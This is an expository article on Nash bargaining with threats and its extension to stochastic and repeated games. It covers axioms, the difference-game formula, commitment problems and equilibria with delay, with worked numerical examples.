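# Bargaining with threats in stochastic games: recursive solutions, uniqueness, renegotiation and learning

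## Background: bargaining problems, threats and games with changing states

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can only get together. In many disputes, the parties also affect one another while they have no agreement. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, give the example of two countries negotiating a treaty on trade or pollution. Until they sign, each country sets its own policy, which harms the other to some extent. The terms a country will accept depend on how it would fare without a treaty, which the other country partly controls. A country that can harm the other during the delay, with little harm to itself, can therefore hold out for a better treaty.

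In 1953, the mathematician John Nash worked out which threats two bargainers would choose and what division would result. Later economists extended his theory to stochastic games, in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next. Both build on an earlier, simpler theory of bargaining without threats.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that neither player can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. A feasible set and a disagreement point then fully describe the situation. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs (u₁, u₂) that the players can reach by coordinating their actions. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, including preferences over gambles. The players can randomize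 between any two agreements, so every point on the line segment between two feasible pairs is also feasible, which makes the set convex.

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair that maximises the product of the two players' gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among the pairs that leave neither player below the disagreement payoff.

The product looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, lists them as four axioms:

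- Scale invariance: if someone multiplies a player's utility numbers by a positive constant, or adds a constant to them, the solution changes by the same conversion and in no other way.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff.
- Efficiency: the players leave no available gain unused.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the players would settle on some bargain, and other bargains then become unavailable while the disagreement point stays put, they still settle on it.

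To prove this, we can set the disagreement point at zero and rescale both utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then have a sum above 2. If one did, the line from (1, 1) to that pair would lie inside the convex set, and a point on it close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So the whole feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and efficiency make (1, 1) the solution for that square. The original set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is its solution too.

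Take a surplus of 10 that two players value one for one, with disagreement payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. Agreement adds 8 to what they would have had anyway. The product is largest when they share those 8 equally, so player 1 gets 2 + 4 = 6 and player 2 gets 0 + 4 = 4. (The product is 4 × 4 = 16; an even division of the 10 would give 3 × 5 = 15.)

Now suppose that player 1 can take an action during a disagreement that lowers its own payoff by one unit and player 2's by three. The disagreement point moves to (1, −3), agreement adds 12, and the division becomes 7 and 3. Player 1 gains from lowering its own disagreement payoff because player 2's falls by more. The 1950 theory takes the disagreement point as given, so it does not cover this action.

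As Serrano recounts, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last of the four axioms in 1975 with a well-known alternative, monotonicity, which requires that if the feasible set grows while one player's best possible payoff stays the same, the other player must not lose. Their solution gives the players gains in proportion to the most that each could gain. The two rules can differ a good deal. In one of Serrano's examples, two people split a dollar, and the second hardly cares about anything beyond fifty cents. Nash's rule gives them half each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the second person only about a third, because the most that person could gain is worth only about half of the most the first could gain.

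### Side payments and enforcement

That disagreement disappears when utility is transferable, as much of the later work assumes. Transferable utility means that players can pass payoff to one another one for one, as with money that both value at a constant rate. They can then divide the largest attainable total in any way. If payoffs are measured as gains over the disagreement point, the bargains that leave neither player worse off form a triangle that is symmetric between the players. Requiring symmetry and efficiency is then enough to give them equal gains.

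Nash's own barter example shows that allowing money payments can change both which goods are traded and how the gains are divided. Bill and Jack swap small goods and have no money. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities in the example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a total of 17. If the same numbers are dollar values and the two can make payments, the best total is 18, because Bill keeps the ball, which he values more than Jack does. A payment from Bill then leaves each man 9 ahead.

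Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the solutions Nash, Raiffa and Selten proposed between 1953 and 1960 for games with threats coincide when players can make monetary side payments. Without transferable utility the problem is harder, because each player's utility scale is arbitrary. The sum of the two players' payoffs then has no meaning, and the shape of the feasible set's boundary matters.

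The other standing assumption concerns enforcement. A binding contract is an agreement on future play that an outside party enforces. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) calls a game cooperative when the players can discuss the situation and agree on an enforceable joint plan. Nash needed enforcement for threats as well as bargains, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, and that person would rather drop it once talks have failed. In a passage that Serrano reproduces, he wrote that "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments".

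Abreu and Pearce assume less enforcement by an umpire. In their model, two players can at any time sign a binding contract that fixes their payoffs from then on, but nothing binds their actions before they sign. How much enforcement each result needs matters because many real disputes have no umpire. For example, when two governments disagree over a river, no court can compel either of them.

### The Nash program

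Axioms describe an outcome but not how self-interested players would reach it. In the 1953 paper, Nash therefore derived his solution a second time, from a game in which the steps of negotiation are moves. Economists now call this line of research the Nash program. They take the payoffs implied by a set of axioms and look for a game whose equilibrium yields them. An equilibrium, short for Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own.

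In Nash's negotiation game, two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands fit within the pie, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The game has far too many equilibria. Demands of 90% and 10% form one, since the player who asks for 10% would get nothing by asking for more. Every other pair of demands that exactly uses up the pie is also an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which both players demand everything.

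Nash's remedy was to make the players slightly unsure how large the pie is. A player who demands more then gets more if the two demands are compatible, but raises the risk that they aren't. Both players face the same risk, so in equilibrium the ratio of utility to marginal utility must be the same for both, which is also the condition for maximizing the product of their utilities. As the uncertainty goes to zero, the equilibrium payoffs converge to the Nash bargaining solution.

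The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached nearly the same result in 1982 by a different method. In his game, the players take turns proposing a division, and each rejection delays the next proposal by one period. A payoff one period later is worth only δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. This game also has many Nash equilibria, but some of them rest on threats that nobody would carry out. For example, a player might threaten to refuse anything below 90%, but would do better to accept 60% if it were offered.

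Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that the strategies never produce. Rubinstein's game has only one subgame-perfect outcome. When both players value money at a constant rate, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie and the other player accepts the rest at once. With δ = 0.9 the shares are about 52.6% and 47.4%, and with δ = 0.99 they are about 50.25% and 49.75%. The outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as δ approaches 1, and this also holds for general utilities.

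Two such different games lead to the same division, which is decent evidence that the product rule is more than a quirk of the axioms, though weaker evidence than it may seem. Serrano notes that a trivial game can produce any solution. In that game, players receive the recommended payoffs if they all name them, and otherwise they all get a bad outcome. A result in the Nash program is therefore informative only to the extent that its game resembles a negotiation people might conduct, and Serrano is reluctant to call such results "foundations".

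### Stochastic games

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to bargain over. Its minmax value is the number v such that player 1 has a strategy, possibly randomized, that secures at least v on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v on average whatever player 1 does. For example, suppose player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, and player 2 then pays player 1 an amount that is 3 or 0 in the top row and 1 or 2 in the bottom row, depending on the column. The value is 1.5, because player 1 secures that average by choosing the top row a quarter of the time, and player 2 pays no more than that on average by choosing each column half the time. Zero-sum games matter for bargaining because a contest of threats has much the same structure.

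*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games that move between states. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes this as the first general model of a dynamic game. *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015) sets out a version played over a sequence of periods, in each of which the game is in one of finitely many states. The players see the current state and all past actions, and then each chooses an action. The state z and the actions a together determine each player i's payoff gᵢ(z, a) and the probability of each possible next state.

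A player's payoff for the whole game is the expected discounted average

(1 − δ) × [g(period 1) + δ g(period 2) + δ² g(period 3) + …].

The factor (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one, so a player who gets 5 in every period has a payoff of 5. With δ = 0.9, the current period has a tenth of the weight, and the rest is on the continuation value, which is what the player expects to receive from the next period onward.

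Suppose the two countries with the pollution dispute share a lake, which is either clean or dirty. Each country can treat its waste or dump it, and dumping makes a dirty lake more likely next year. If one country threatens to dump and then does so, it hurts its neighbour this year. It may also leave both negotiating next year over a dirty lake, where each has different things to lose. Players in a stochastic game have to consider this second effect when choosing threats, and it can easily be the larger one if they are patient.

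A stationary strategy (or Markov strategy) depends only on the current state. In the lake example, one such strategy is to treat waste when the lake is clean and dump it when the lake is dirty. Shapley proved that both players have optimal stationary strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with discounting. He also showed that a set of equations linking the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow uniquely determines those values.

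No comparable result fixes the payoffs when the players' interests partly coincide. The problem arises even in repeated games, which are stochastic games with a single state. Suppose two players each get 3 in a period when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the game is played once, both defect. If it is repeated, they can cooperate on the understanding that any defection ends cooperation for good. A defector then gets 5 once and 1 in every later period. With discount factor δ, this averages 5 − 4δ per period, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating when δ is at least one half.

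The same punishment supports other arrangements. Player 1 could defect in every second period while player 2 keeps cooperating, which gives them averages of roughly 4 and 1.5. Player 2 accepts this because refusing brings only 1. The folk theorem generalizes this example. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other side can hold that player. Any feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs can be achieved in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough, and with two players this remains true of subgame-perfect equilibrium. Requiring threats to be credible, which picked out a single outcome in Rubinstein's game, therefore rules out none of these payoff pairs when players are patient enough.

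Binding contracts alone do not solve the problem either. Abreu and Pearce show that when players can sign enforceable contracts but keep affecting each other's payoffs until they do, a folk theorem still holds for the efficient divisions. Almost any way of sharing the full gains can be an equilibrium. They note that earlier models of this kind also have equilibria in which the players agree only after a long delay, which can waste part of the gains.

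Nash's 1953 theory gives a single division for one game in which an umpire enforces agreements. Extending it to stochastic games raises three questions. How can one construct a solution over many states when the disagreement payoffs in each state depend on the bargains players would strike in possible later states? Under what conditions is that solution unique? And would players still reach it if they could renegotiate, had nobody to enforce their agreements, or were still learning what game they were in?

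## Nash's two-stage threat game

Nash's theory of threats adds a negotiation to an ordinary two-player game, in which each pair of actions gives a pair of payoffs. Each player first commits to a threat, which may be a random mixture of actions. After the players learn each other's threats, each demands a payoff without seeing the other's demand. If some feasible pair of payoffs satisfies both demands, the players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote Nash's description of this as a two-move game, because only the threats and the demands are decisions.

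Suppose for now that the players' demands always lead to the Nash bargaining solution, with the expected payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point. Abreu and Pearce use this shorter form of the theory in their 2007 paper. Choosing threats is then itself a game, the threat game, in which each player judges a threat only by the bargain it leads to. If both players choose as the theory predicts, they reach an agreement and neither carries out a threat.

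### Why the threat game has one payoff pair

The threat game is strictly competitive, meaning that whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the opposite preference. This is true even though most games that give people something to bargain about have some outcomes that are better for both players than others. The Nash bargaining solution is always efficient, so every pair of threats leads to a point on the efficient boundary of the feasible set, where one player can gain only if the other loses.

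Suppose threats m₁ and m₂ form an equilibrium and lead to payoffs (u₁, u₂). If player 2 switched to another threat, player 2 would get at most u₂, so player 1 would get at least u₁. Player 1 can therefore secure u₁ by choosing m₁, whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can likewise secure u₂ by choosing m₂. No other equilibrium can give either player less. It can't give either player more, because the other would then get less, so every equilibrium has the same payoffs.

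The threats are also interchangeable. If m₁′ and m₂′ form another equilibrium, then m₁ and m₂′ form one too, with the same payoffs. The players therefore need not coordinate on an equilibrium, as they usually must when a game has several. The order of moves doesn't matter either, since a player who had to announce a threat first could still secure the same payoff.

All this assumes that an equilibrium exists in which each player settles on one threat. A threat can itself be a mixture of actions, and Nash used a geometric argument to show that players don't also need to randomize over which mixture to threaten. At the Nash bargaining solution, the line from the disagreement point up to the solution rises as steeply as the boundary falls there (at a corner of the boundary, as steeply as some line that touches the feasible set at that corner). Where the boundary is smooth, all disagreement points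 on this line lead to the same bargain. Points below the line lead to bargains at least as good for player 1.

If player 2's threat is fixed and two of player 1's threats both put the disagreement point on or below the line, then any mixture of them does too, because the resulting point lies between the other two. So the threats that bring player 1 at least a given payoff form a convex set. A standard fixed-point theorem requires this convexity to guarantee an equilibrium without randomization over threats. Abreu and Pearce call the payoffs at this equilibrium the Nash bargaining with threats (NBWT) payoffs.

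### The formula with side payments

With transferable utility, the players share the largest joint payoff, s, and each gains the same amount over the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. Player 1 therefore gets

d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (s + (d₁ − d₂))/2,

and player 2 gets (s − (d₁ − d₂))/2. The threats matter only through the difference d₁ − d₂, which player 1 wants to raise and player 2 wants to lower. They are in effect playing a zero-sum game, the difference game, whose payoff in each cell is player 1's payoff minus player 2's. If d, without a subscript, stands for the minmax value of that game, the final payoffs are

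(s + d)/2 for player 1 and (s − d)/2 for player 2.

To solve a game, one finds the cell with the largest total payoff and solves a single zero-sum game. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) credit this simple form to a 1984 work by Shapley.

In their 2015 paper, Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the formula finds an advantage that is easy to miss. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

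| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The game looks symmetric. Two cells give the highest joint payoff, 3, and each player prefers a different one. The most each player can guarantee is an average payoff of 0, which player 1 gets by choosing each row half the time and player 2 by choosing the left column two-thirds of the time. An equal split of 1.5 each therefore seems natural.

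Player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 1 in both cells of the top row and −1 in both cells of the bottom row. Player 1 alone determines the difference and chooses the top row, so d = 1. Player 1 gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and player 2 gets (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Player 2's threat has no effect in this game. If player 2 threatens the left column, the disagreement point is (2, 1), which already sums to the 3 available, so agreement adds nothing. If player 2 threatens the right column, the disagreement point is (−1, −2). Agreement then adds 6, each player gains 3, and the split is again 2 and 1. By threatening the top row, player 1 gives up the guarantee of 0, since the right column would leave player 1 with −1, but player 2 with −2. If player 1 had threatened the safe half-and-half mixture instead, the expected difference between the players' disagreement payoffs would have been 0 and the split 1.5 each.

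An older approach, which goes back to John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Shapley, does use the guarantees. It gives both players the same gain over what each can guarantee alone. A game in Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper brings out the problem:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1 and player 2 can guarantee 0, so the older rule divides the total of 6 into 3.5 and 2.5. The differences are −4 and −2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so d = 0 and the NBWT payoffs are 3 each. Now change the bottom left cell to (−1, 0), so that player 1 may lose a unit by choosing the bottom row. The guarantees do not change, so the older rule still gives 3.5 and 2.5. The value of the difference game falls to −1, however, and the NBWT payoffs become 2.5 and 3.5. The older rule ignores player 1's possible loss because it assumes that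 player 1 chooses the top row when calculating player 1's guarantee of 1, but the bottom row when calculating player 2's guarantee of 0.

NBWT still never gives players less than they can guarantee. If player 1 threatens to play a strategy that guarantees g, player 1's disagreement payoff is at least g and player 2's is at most s − g. The difference d is then at least 2g − s, so player 1's NBWT payoff, (s + d)/2, is at least g.

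Kalai and Kalai call this division the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, because they split the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their two payoffs in each cell. In the competitive part, player 1 gets half the difference between those payoffs and player 2 loses the same amount. In the first example, the cooperative part is worth 1.5 to each player and the competitive part moves 0.5 from player 2 to player 1.

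Kalai and Kalai also derived the coco value from axioms. One of them is payoff dominance, which roughly means that a player who does better than the opponent in every cell should not end up with less. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this unreasonable for more than two players. They derive the same two-player division from other axioms, which also cover larger groups:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the largest joint payoff.
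- Symmetry: players in identical positions have the same value.
- Additivity: the value of playing two unrelated games is the sum of their separate values.
- Null player: a player whose actions affect nobody's payoff, and whose own payoff is always zero, has value zero.
- Balanced threats: with two players, if s and d are both zero, each player has value zero.

The older rule violates the new axiom, balanced threats. If one subtracts 3 from every payoff in the second table, s and d are both zero, but the older rule still gives player 1 half a unit at player 2's expense. Kohlberg and Neyman motivate the axiom with a public official who might use the power to shift rewards between people, and whose position is worth nothing without that power. For example, suppose an official can grant or refuse a builder a permit worth 10, at no personal cost either way. Then s = 10 and d = 0, so the official's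 position is worth 5, presumably as a bribe. The solution measures what players can extract with threats, and the axioms don't imply that the result is morally fair.

### Weights in place of payments

The formula adds and subtracts the two players' payoffs, which makes no sense without transferable utility. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) handle this case with a method of Shapley's. They multiply player 1's payoffs by a weight λ₁ and player 2's by a weight λ₂, and treat the weighted payoffs as transferable. They then apply the (s + d)/2 formula and divide each player's result by that player's weight to return to the original units. For most weights, the players could reach the resulting pair of payoffs only by making a payment, which they can't do. If the players can reach it just by coordinating their actions, it is the solution. In two-player games the method gives the same answer as Nash's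 threat game, so exactly one such pair exists.

In the second table, the formula with equal weights gives 3 each, but player 1 can't get more than 2 in any cell. If each unit of player 1's payoff counts twice, the top row becomes (2, 5) and (4, 4), so s = 8. The differences are −3 and 0 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so d = 0 and each player gets 4 in weighted units. In the original units that is (2, 4), the top right cell. The product rule gives the same result directly. If player 1 threatens the bottom row, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and no feasible pair has a larger product than 2 × 4. Without payments, player 1 therefore gets 2 and player 2 gets 4, instead of 3 each, because player 2 can no longer pay player 1 not to carry out the threat.

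The method works because, for suitable weights, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the weighted sum λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ and makes the weighted gains λ₁(u₁ − d₁) and λ₂(u₂ − d₂) equal. The players therefore compete over λ₁d₁ − λ₂d₂ just as they would compete over d₁ − d₂ if they could make payments to each other. Kohlberg and Neyman compare the weights to market-clearing prices, since both come from the data of the problem. They also mention a lively debate among game theorists about whether the method is philosophically sound. The debate matters little with two players, because Nash's solution doesn't rely on the weights, but it matters more for larger groups, where several solutions may exist.

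### How the demands select a division

In his negotiation model, Nash could not assume that the second move follows the product rule, because any two demands that exactly use up the available gains form an equilibrium. If any efficient division could follow, a player choosing a threat in the first move could not tell what it was worth.

Nash's remedy is to make the players slightly uncertain about the size of the pie, which smooths the edge of the feasible set. Demands x₁ and x₂, measured from the disagreement point, succeed with probability h(x₁, x₂), so the players' expected payoffs are x₁h and x₂h. The function h equals 1 inside the feasible set and falls quickly but continuously towards zero outside it. The demands that maximise x₁x₂h are an equilibrium, because with x₂ fixed, any change in x₁ that raised x₁h would also raise x₁x₂h, and the same argument applies to player 2. As h gets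 steeper, these demands approach the feasible pair with the largest product.

Duman and Trockel build on a 1987 proof by Eric van Damme to work out the equilibrium for one family of such functions. Suppose the players divide a pie of size 1 and each player's utility equals their share. When the demands x₁ and x₂ add up to more than 1, they succeed with probability exp(−(x₁ + x₂ − 1)²/ε), where ε is the amount of smoothing. The game then has only one equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, each player demands about 0.546 and the demands succeed about 92% of the time. With ε = 0.01, those figures are about 0.505 and 99%.

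Demands near 0.9 and 0.1 can't be an equilibrium here. Asking for 0.01 more would give the player with the small demand 10% more if the demands succeed, but would give the other player only about 1% more. The added risk of failure is the same for both, so a risk just high enough to deter the player with the large demand is too low to deter the player with the small one.

In *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called Nash's smoothing argument ingenious and mathematically sound, but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel object more specifically that the symmetry of the result comes from the symmetry of the smoothing. They pick a number α between 0 and 1 and replace h by h^(1/(2α)) in player 1's payoff and by h^(1/(2(1−α))) in player 2's. Setting α = 1/2 gives Nash's version. For any other α, the same reasoning selects the division that maximises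 x₁^α x₂^(1−α). They conclude that every efficient equilibrium of the demand game is stable in this sense for exactly one α, so this kind of stability doesn't single out the symmetric equilibrium.

The mathematics seems right, but the asymmetric versions are harder to interpret. With α = 2/3, player 2's chance of success is the square of player 1's, so 90% for player 1 would mean 81% for player 2. But if the only uncertainty is the size of the pie, both players succeed when their demands are compatible and fail otherwise, so their probabilities must be equal. Different probabilities would make sense if the players held different beliefs about the pie. Smoothing therefore supports the equal-weight product for players who share the same uncertainty, which is a fairly natural assumption but is also what introduces the symmetry.

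Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, instead formalize a suggestion that Nash made, but didn't pursue, about choosing among the equilibria of the two-stage game. They describe the result as an arguably more solid foundation for the solution.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

A larger worry is that the threats may not be credible. In the second table, when payments are possible, player 1 gets 3 by threatening to play the bottom row, even though playing it would leave player 1 with nothing. If talks failed and the players could choose afresh, player 1 would choose the top row and player 2 the left column, for payoffs of 1 and 5. If player 2 foresees this, player 2 has no reason to pay anything. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that the threat would be ignored as not credible in a purely competitive analysis, but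 they think it has to be considered in a cooperative process.

Nash dealt with the problem by assuming an umpire who holds the players to their threats as well as to their agreements. The first table shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that the players can't bind themselves, and that after a breakdown they play some equilibrium of the underlying game. The three equilibria are the top left cell, with payoffs (2, 1), the bottom right cell, with payoffs (1, 2), and one in which both players randomize and each gets 0 on average. As disagreement points, these lead to divisions of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) respectively, so player 1's advantage is no longer assured. Player 1 can secure a payoff of 2 only if bound to the top row even when player 2 is bound to the right column, where the bottom row would give player 1 a payoff of 1 instead of −1.

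The demands require commitment as well. If they are incompatible, the players must carry out their threats and can't bargain again under Nash's rules, even though an agreement that both would prefer is still available. In the smoothed game, the demands are occasionally incompatible even when both players follow their equilibrium strategies.

Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled the bargaining explicitly as alternating offers with some risk that the talks break down. They also analysed a version without commitment. The results differed from those of the standard models, and Houba and Bolt could recover the original results only by adding assumptions, which they believe the standard analysis makes implicitly.

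The division Nash derived is well founded when players can commit to their threats. A government can come close to this with a law that imposes sanctions automatically if talks fail by a certain date, although it could repeal the law. Two neighbours arguing over a fence usually have no such means of commitment. Abreu and Pearce reduce the commitment the theory needs by letting the players bargain over many periods, so that a threat binds for only one period at a time. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in that setting.

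## Threats carried out while bargaining continues

Under Nash's rules, incompatible demands end the negotiation, and the players must carry out their threats. In most disputes, however, the two sides would return to bargaining. A strike, for example, may cost both sides a week's income before talks resume. To model this, economists let the players repeat the underlying game each period until they sign a contract.

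Abreu and Pearce set out such a game in their 2007 paper. At the start of each round, each player chooses a demand and an action. During the round, the players collect the payoffs from their actions, and either can accept the other's demand at any moment, which creates a binding contract. If neither accepts, they choose again in the next round. The actions serve as threats that the players carry out for as long as they disagree.

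These rules still allow almost any efficient division, so the model needs a way to select an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce (2015) select one in two-person repeated games with contracts, using reasoning analogous to their argument for Nash's two-stage game. They add that the analysis can extend to stochastic games, which they study in a 2009 working paper, *Implementing the Nash Program in Stochastic Games*.

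### The disagreement point for a single period

A simple calculation shows why Nash's static answer can return in a repeated game. It is an illustration and not Abreu and Pearce's proof. Suppose that in each period the players first commit to threats m for that period only, and then make their demands. If the demands clash, the players carry out the threats, receive the payoffs g(m) for one period, and bargain again in the next. Both expect to agree then on the payoffs u. With a common discount factor δ, today's disagreement point is

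d = (1 − δ)g(m) + δu.

Subtracting this from u gives

u − d = (1 − δ)(u − g(m)).

If the players fail to agree today, each loses only one period's worth of the gains from agreement. Both players' gains shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

If the players strike the same bargain in every period, u has to be the Nash bargaining solution for a disagreement point d that itself depends on u. Whether u is the solution depends only on the slope of the line from d to u. Since d lies on the line between g(m) and u, the line from g(m) to u has the same slope. Therefore, u solves the bargaining problem with disagreement point d exactly when it solves the problem with disagreement point g(m). (If g(m) is already efficient, agreement adds nothing and u equals g(m) in both problems.) The only bargain the players can repeat in every period is thus the one Nash's static theory gives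 for the same threats, whatever the discount factor.

The players also have the same reasons to choose one threat over another. With transferable utility, player 1's payoff minus player 2's in today's bargain is

(1 − δ)(g₁(m) − g₂(m)) + δ(u₁ − u₂).

Today's threats affect only the first term, so the players compete over g₁ − g₂, as they do in Nash's difference game.

In the symmetric-looking game from Kohlberg and Neyman, the players share a total of 3, and player 1 secures 2 of it by threatening the top row. Suppose that player 2 threatens the right column, and that carrying out both threats for one period gives payoffs of −1 and −2. If δ = 0.9 and the players expect to agree on (2, 1) tomorrow, the disagreement point today is (1.7, 0.7). Agreeing today adds a total of 0.6, which the players split equally, so they again receive (2, 1).

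Suppose that player 1, for today only, threatens to choose each row with probability 1/2. Today's bargain becomes (1.95, 1.05). Player 1 loses only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the same change in the static game, because the threat lasts for one period and both players expect player 1 to return to the top row tomorrow.

Most of player 1's advantage today therefore comes from the threats both players expect in later periods. If they expected an equal split from tomorrow onward, threatening the top row today would raise player 1's payoff only from 1.5 to 1.55. But they cannot reasonably expect that, since player 1 will be able to make the same threat tomorrow.

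The calculation depends on the players being equally patient. If they have different discount factors, their gains shrink by different factors, 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂. Suppose δ₁ = 0.9, δ₂ = 0.8 and contracts still fix a constant payoff per period. With transferable utility, the players have equal gains over d, so a tenth of player 1's gain over g(m) must equal a fifth of player 2's. Player 1 then gets two-thirds of the total gain over g(m), instead of half, because the more patient player loses less by waiting. Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model avoids this complication by giving both players the same rate of interest.

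### The commitment that remains

In the repeated game, a threat binds only until the next period, and the players can still reach an agreement afterwards. This answers much, but not all, of the objection that players would not carry out a threat that lowers their own payoff.

In the example above, suppose that the demands clash and player 2 plays the right column. Player 1 gets −1 in that period by playing the top row as threatened, but could get 1 by switching to the bottom row. With δ = 0.9 and agreement on (2, 1) expected next period, carrying out the threat gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.7 and switching gives 1.9. The gain of 0.2 is a tenth of what it would be if the game were played once, but player 1 still prefers to switch. Player 1 also isn't punished for switching, because the players agree on (2, 1) next period in either case.

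Players must therefore be committed to their actions for one period. In the 2007 model they are, because they can change their actions only at the start of a round. This assumption is more realistic when actions are hard to reverse quickly. For example, a union that has called its members out for the day can't easily restart the factory by noon, whereas a government that has carried out a threat to close a border crossing can reopen it with a phone call.

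When periods are shorter, a player loses less by carrying out a threat. With δ = 0.99, sticking to the top row lowers player 1's average payoff by only 0.02, and the division is still (2, 1). So the theory requires only a small amount of commitment, as long as the players have it again in every period. The contract still needs full enforcement.

### Negotiations with many possible outcomes

Letting players collect payoffs while they bargain does not by itself lead to a single division. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, cite two earlier studies of wage bargaining, by Fernandez and Glazer and by Haller and Holden. In those studies, a union without a new contract decides each period whether to strike or work at the old wage, so rejecting an offer and going on strike are separate decisions. Both studies found many subgame-perfect equilibria, some with strikes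 before agreement.

In a simple version, a firm's output is worth 1 per period, the old wage is 0.4, and a strike leaves both sides with nothing for that period. The union and the firm take turns proposing a permanent wage, as in Rubinstein's game, with the union going first. In one equilibrium, the union never strikes, so the firm has no reason to pay more and the wage stays at 0.4.

In another equilibrium, the union strikes whenever the firm rejects its proposal, but works at the old wage after rejecting a proposal from the firm. With δ = 0.9, the firm accepts a wage of about 0.72 at once. The union's threat is credible because, if it fails to strike, both sides expect that it will never strike and that the wage will stay at 0.4. Striking for one period and then accepting the firm's next proposal, about 0.68, is worth about 0.62 to the union on average, which is better than 0.4 forever.

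Nash's threat theory gives a different wage, 0.5. The firm has no threat to choose. The union can threaten a strike, in which both sides get nothing, or work at the old wage, in which it gets 0.2 less than the firm, and it threatens the strike because that comparison favors it.

Busch and Wen replace the strike decision with a general two-player game, the disagreement game, which the players play once after every rejected offer. An agreement divides a surplus of 1 per period from then on. One of their examples uses this disagreement game:

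| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| Bottom | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better in the current period by choosing bottom, and player 2 by choosing right, whatever the other does. If they always play this way during disagreement, both get 0 until they agree, and they agree immediately on Rubinstein's division. Player 1, who proposes first, gets about 0.53 when δ = 0.9.

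The game also has an equilibrium that favours player 2. Whenever player 2 rejects an offer, player 1 chooses the top row and player 2 the right column, for payoffs of −0.2 and 0.6. Player 1 accepts the loss of 0.2 because player 2 makes up for it in the next proposal. If player 2 fails to do so, both players return to Rubinstein's division. Player 2 still gains 0.4 for the period after compensating player 1, and so loses less by rejecting an offer. Player 1 therefore has to offer more at the start and keeps only 0.6/(1 + δ), or about 0.32. A mirror-image equilibrium favours player 1.

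This result depends on the payoffs in the disagreement game. In another of Busch and Wen's examples, the payoffs of 0.6 rise to 0.9 and the payoffs of −0.2 fall to −1.1. Player 1 would now lose 1.1 by choosing the top row against the right column, while player 2 would gain only 0.9. That gain is too small for player 2 to compensate player 1, and no other outcome of the disagreement game makes compensation possible. The players therefore get 0 in every period of disagreement, and Rubinstein's division is the only equilibrium outcome. In general, player 2 can get more than in Rubinstein's division only if some outcome of the disagreement game raises player 2's payoff above the minmax payoff by more than player 1 could gain by deviating from it. The size of the surplus from agreement does not affect this condition.

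When a game has several equilibria, the players may also delay agreement. Suppose both expect to agree only after many periods. An earlier serious offer could save both players time, but the other player will reject it if rejection moves them both to the equilibrium that is worst for the player who made the offer. In the game in the table, that equilibrium gives a very patient player about 0.3. Both players are therefore willing to wait as long as the delay leaves each at least that much, so delay can waste up to about 0.4 of the surplus. This can happen even though neither player has private information, which economists had often used to explain delays in bargaining.

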